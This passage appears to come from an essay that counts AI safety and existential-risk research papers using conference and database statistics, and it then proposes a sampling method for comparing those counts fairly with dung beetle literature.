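AI research has changed a great deal since the search by Jehn and colleagues ended in July 2024. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing harm. Some of these researchers are worried about human extinction, but many are not.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the most recent count. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety papers. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was already 999 without that year's NeurIPS papers.

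These conferences also grew, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, about 4.5 times as many. If the share of safety papers had stayed the same, there would have been 41 in 2025 instead of 744, so the growth of the conferences accounts for very little of the increase.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences, including the same three. They found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent, or nearly 1,300 papers, in 2025. The LessWrong post's figure for 2025 is 6.1 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, though both teams used language models and could have made the same mistakes.

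At nearly 1,300 papers a year, ten conferences would match the whole dung beetle collection in little more than three years. But these papers are mostly about how to understand and control AI systems, not about whether humanity will survive. The largest topic in the LessWrong count, with 657 papers, is interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The next largest, with 457, is training models to behave as intended. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception by AI systems, which are closer to the usual extinction scenarios. According to the LessWrong post, it would have been better to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but language models were poor judges of this and people sometimes contradicted one another.

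Silva and Oduro, who criticise AI safety for ignoring racism, report that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly in their abstracts. A search for "human extinction" in the same abstracts would presumably find very few of these papers. A researcher may still have chosen the topic out of fear of extinction, and the results may help to prevent it. A paper on interpretability can also help someone who only wants to find out why a chatbot gets sums wrong.

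A broader definition gives a far larger number. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author and gives this as 21 per cent of the world total. This implies about 56,000 articles in six years, more than 13 times the number in the entire dung beetle collection.

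Most of this has little to do with extinction. The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* covers any research focused on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects, including papers on bias in credit scoring or image recognition with noisy data. It also leaves out some work that is directly about existential risk. Research agendas, arguments about what AI ethics should contain, and research on indirect effects, such as how widespread use of AI might destabilise governments, do not normally count. Public policy papers are also less likely to count. Because ETO's total omits a good part of extinction research, it can't be used as an upper limit on the number of such papers.

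Older hazards raise the same difficulty. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* (2018) scored papers on climate change and health from 1989 to 2013 from one to three, giving a three to those that discussed existential risk. Papers with the top score received 3 per cent of some 201,000 citations, at an average of 35 each, which implies about 170 papers out of more than 2,100. Their share was lower in the last five years than in the first five. The literature on a danger can therefore grow quickly while a shrinking share of it deals with the worst outcome.

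Research on nuclear war is harder to classify. Jehn and colleagues found that most of it shares few references with the literature on existential risk, and that it did not form a cluster of its own. If this vast literature counts as work on human extinction, papers on dung beetles probably never outnumbered papers on extinction.

### How to run a fair recount

To get later counts that are comparable with Bostrom's, someone with access to Scopus could first try to reproduce his chart. They could search for his four phrases, limit the results to works published up to 2012, and try each choice of search fields to see which comes closest to the heights of the bars. No choice would match exactly, because Scopus has added older records since then. But the closest would probably be the one Bostrom used, and the same settings would give exact-phrase counts for each later year.

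Each field needs more than one search phrase. The beetle search should include the scientific name of the main group, Scarabaeinae, and the larger genera, because some specialists may use only those. The extinction search should include "existential risk", "existential catastrophe", "omnicide" and other phrases for humanity dying out. Both searches should cover titles, abstracts and keywords in the same database, on the same day and for the same types of document. Books should be counted separately, because a search limited to articles would miss some of the best-known works on existential risk.

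Then somebody has to read a sample. Suppose a search returns *H* records, a share *p* of a random sample is really about the topic, and the search finds a share *r* of a list of papers already known to be about it. The estimated number of papers on the topic is

*N* = *H* × *p* / *r*.

If a search returns 1,000 hits, of which 60 per cent are relevant (*p*), and finds 75 per cent of the known papers (*r*), the estimated number of relevant papers is 1,000 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 800. The first correction lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and a raw hit count includes neither. The articles that Hemmings and colleagues collected could serve as the list of known papers on dung beetles, and the hand-tagged bibliography could serve as the list for existential risk. Neither list is complete, so *r* would be an estimate. A sample of 200 records would give *p* to within about 7 percentage points,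 which is precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 4 to 1 from equal numbers.

The readers would need a rule for deciding which papers are about human extinction. A sensible rule is to count a paper only if one of its main questions is whether something could kill everyone, or how to prevent that. They could apply the same rule to samples from the literatures on AI safety, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and report those results separately. Anyone who thinks all work on nuclear war counts could then add it to the total.

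Yearly results, as a share of all records in the database, would show whether either field is growing faster than research in general. Replacing snowboarding and Star Trek with about 50 topics picked at random from Scopus keywords would also help. If "human extinction" came near the bottom of that list, the choice of comparison topics could not explain the result.
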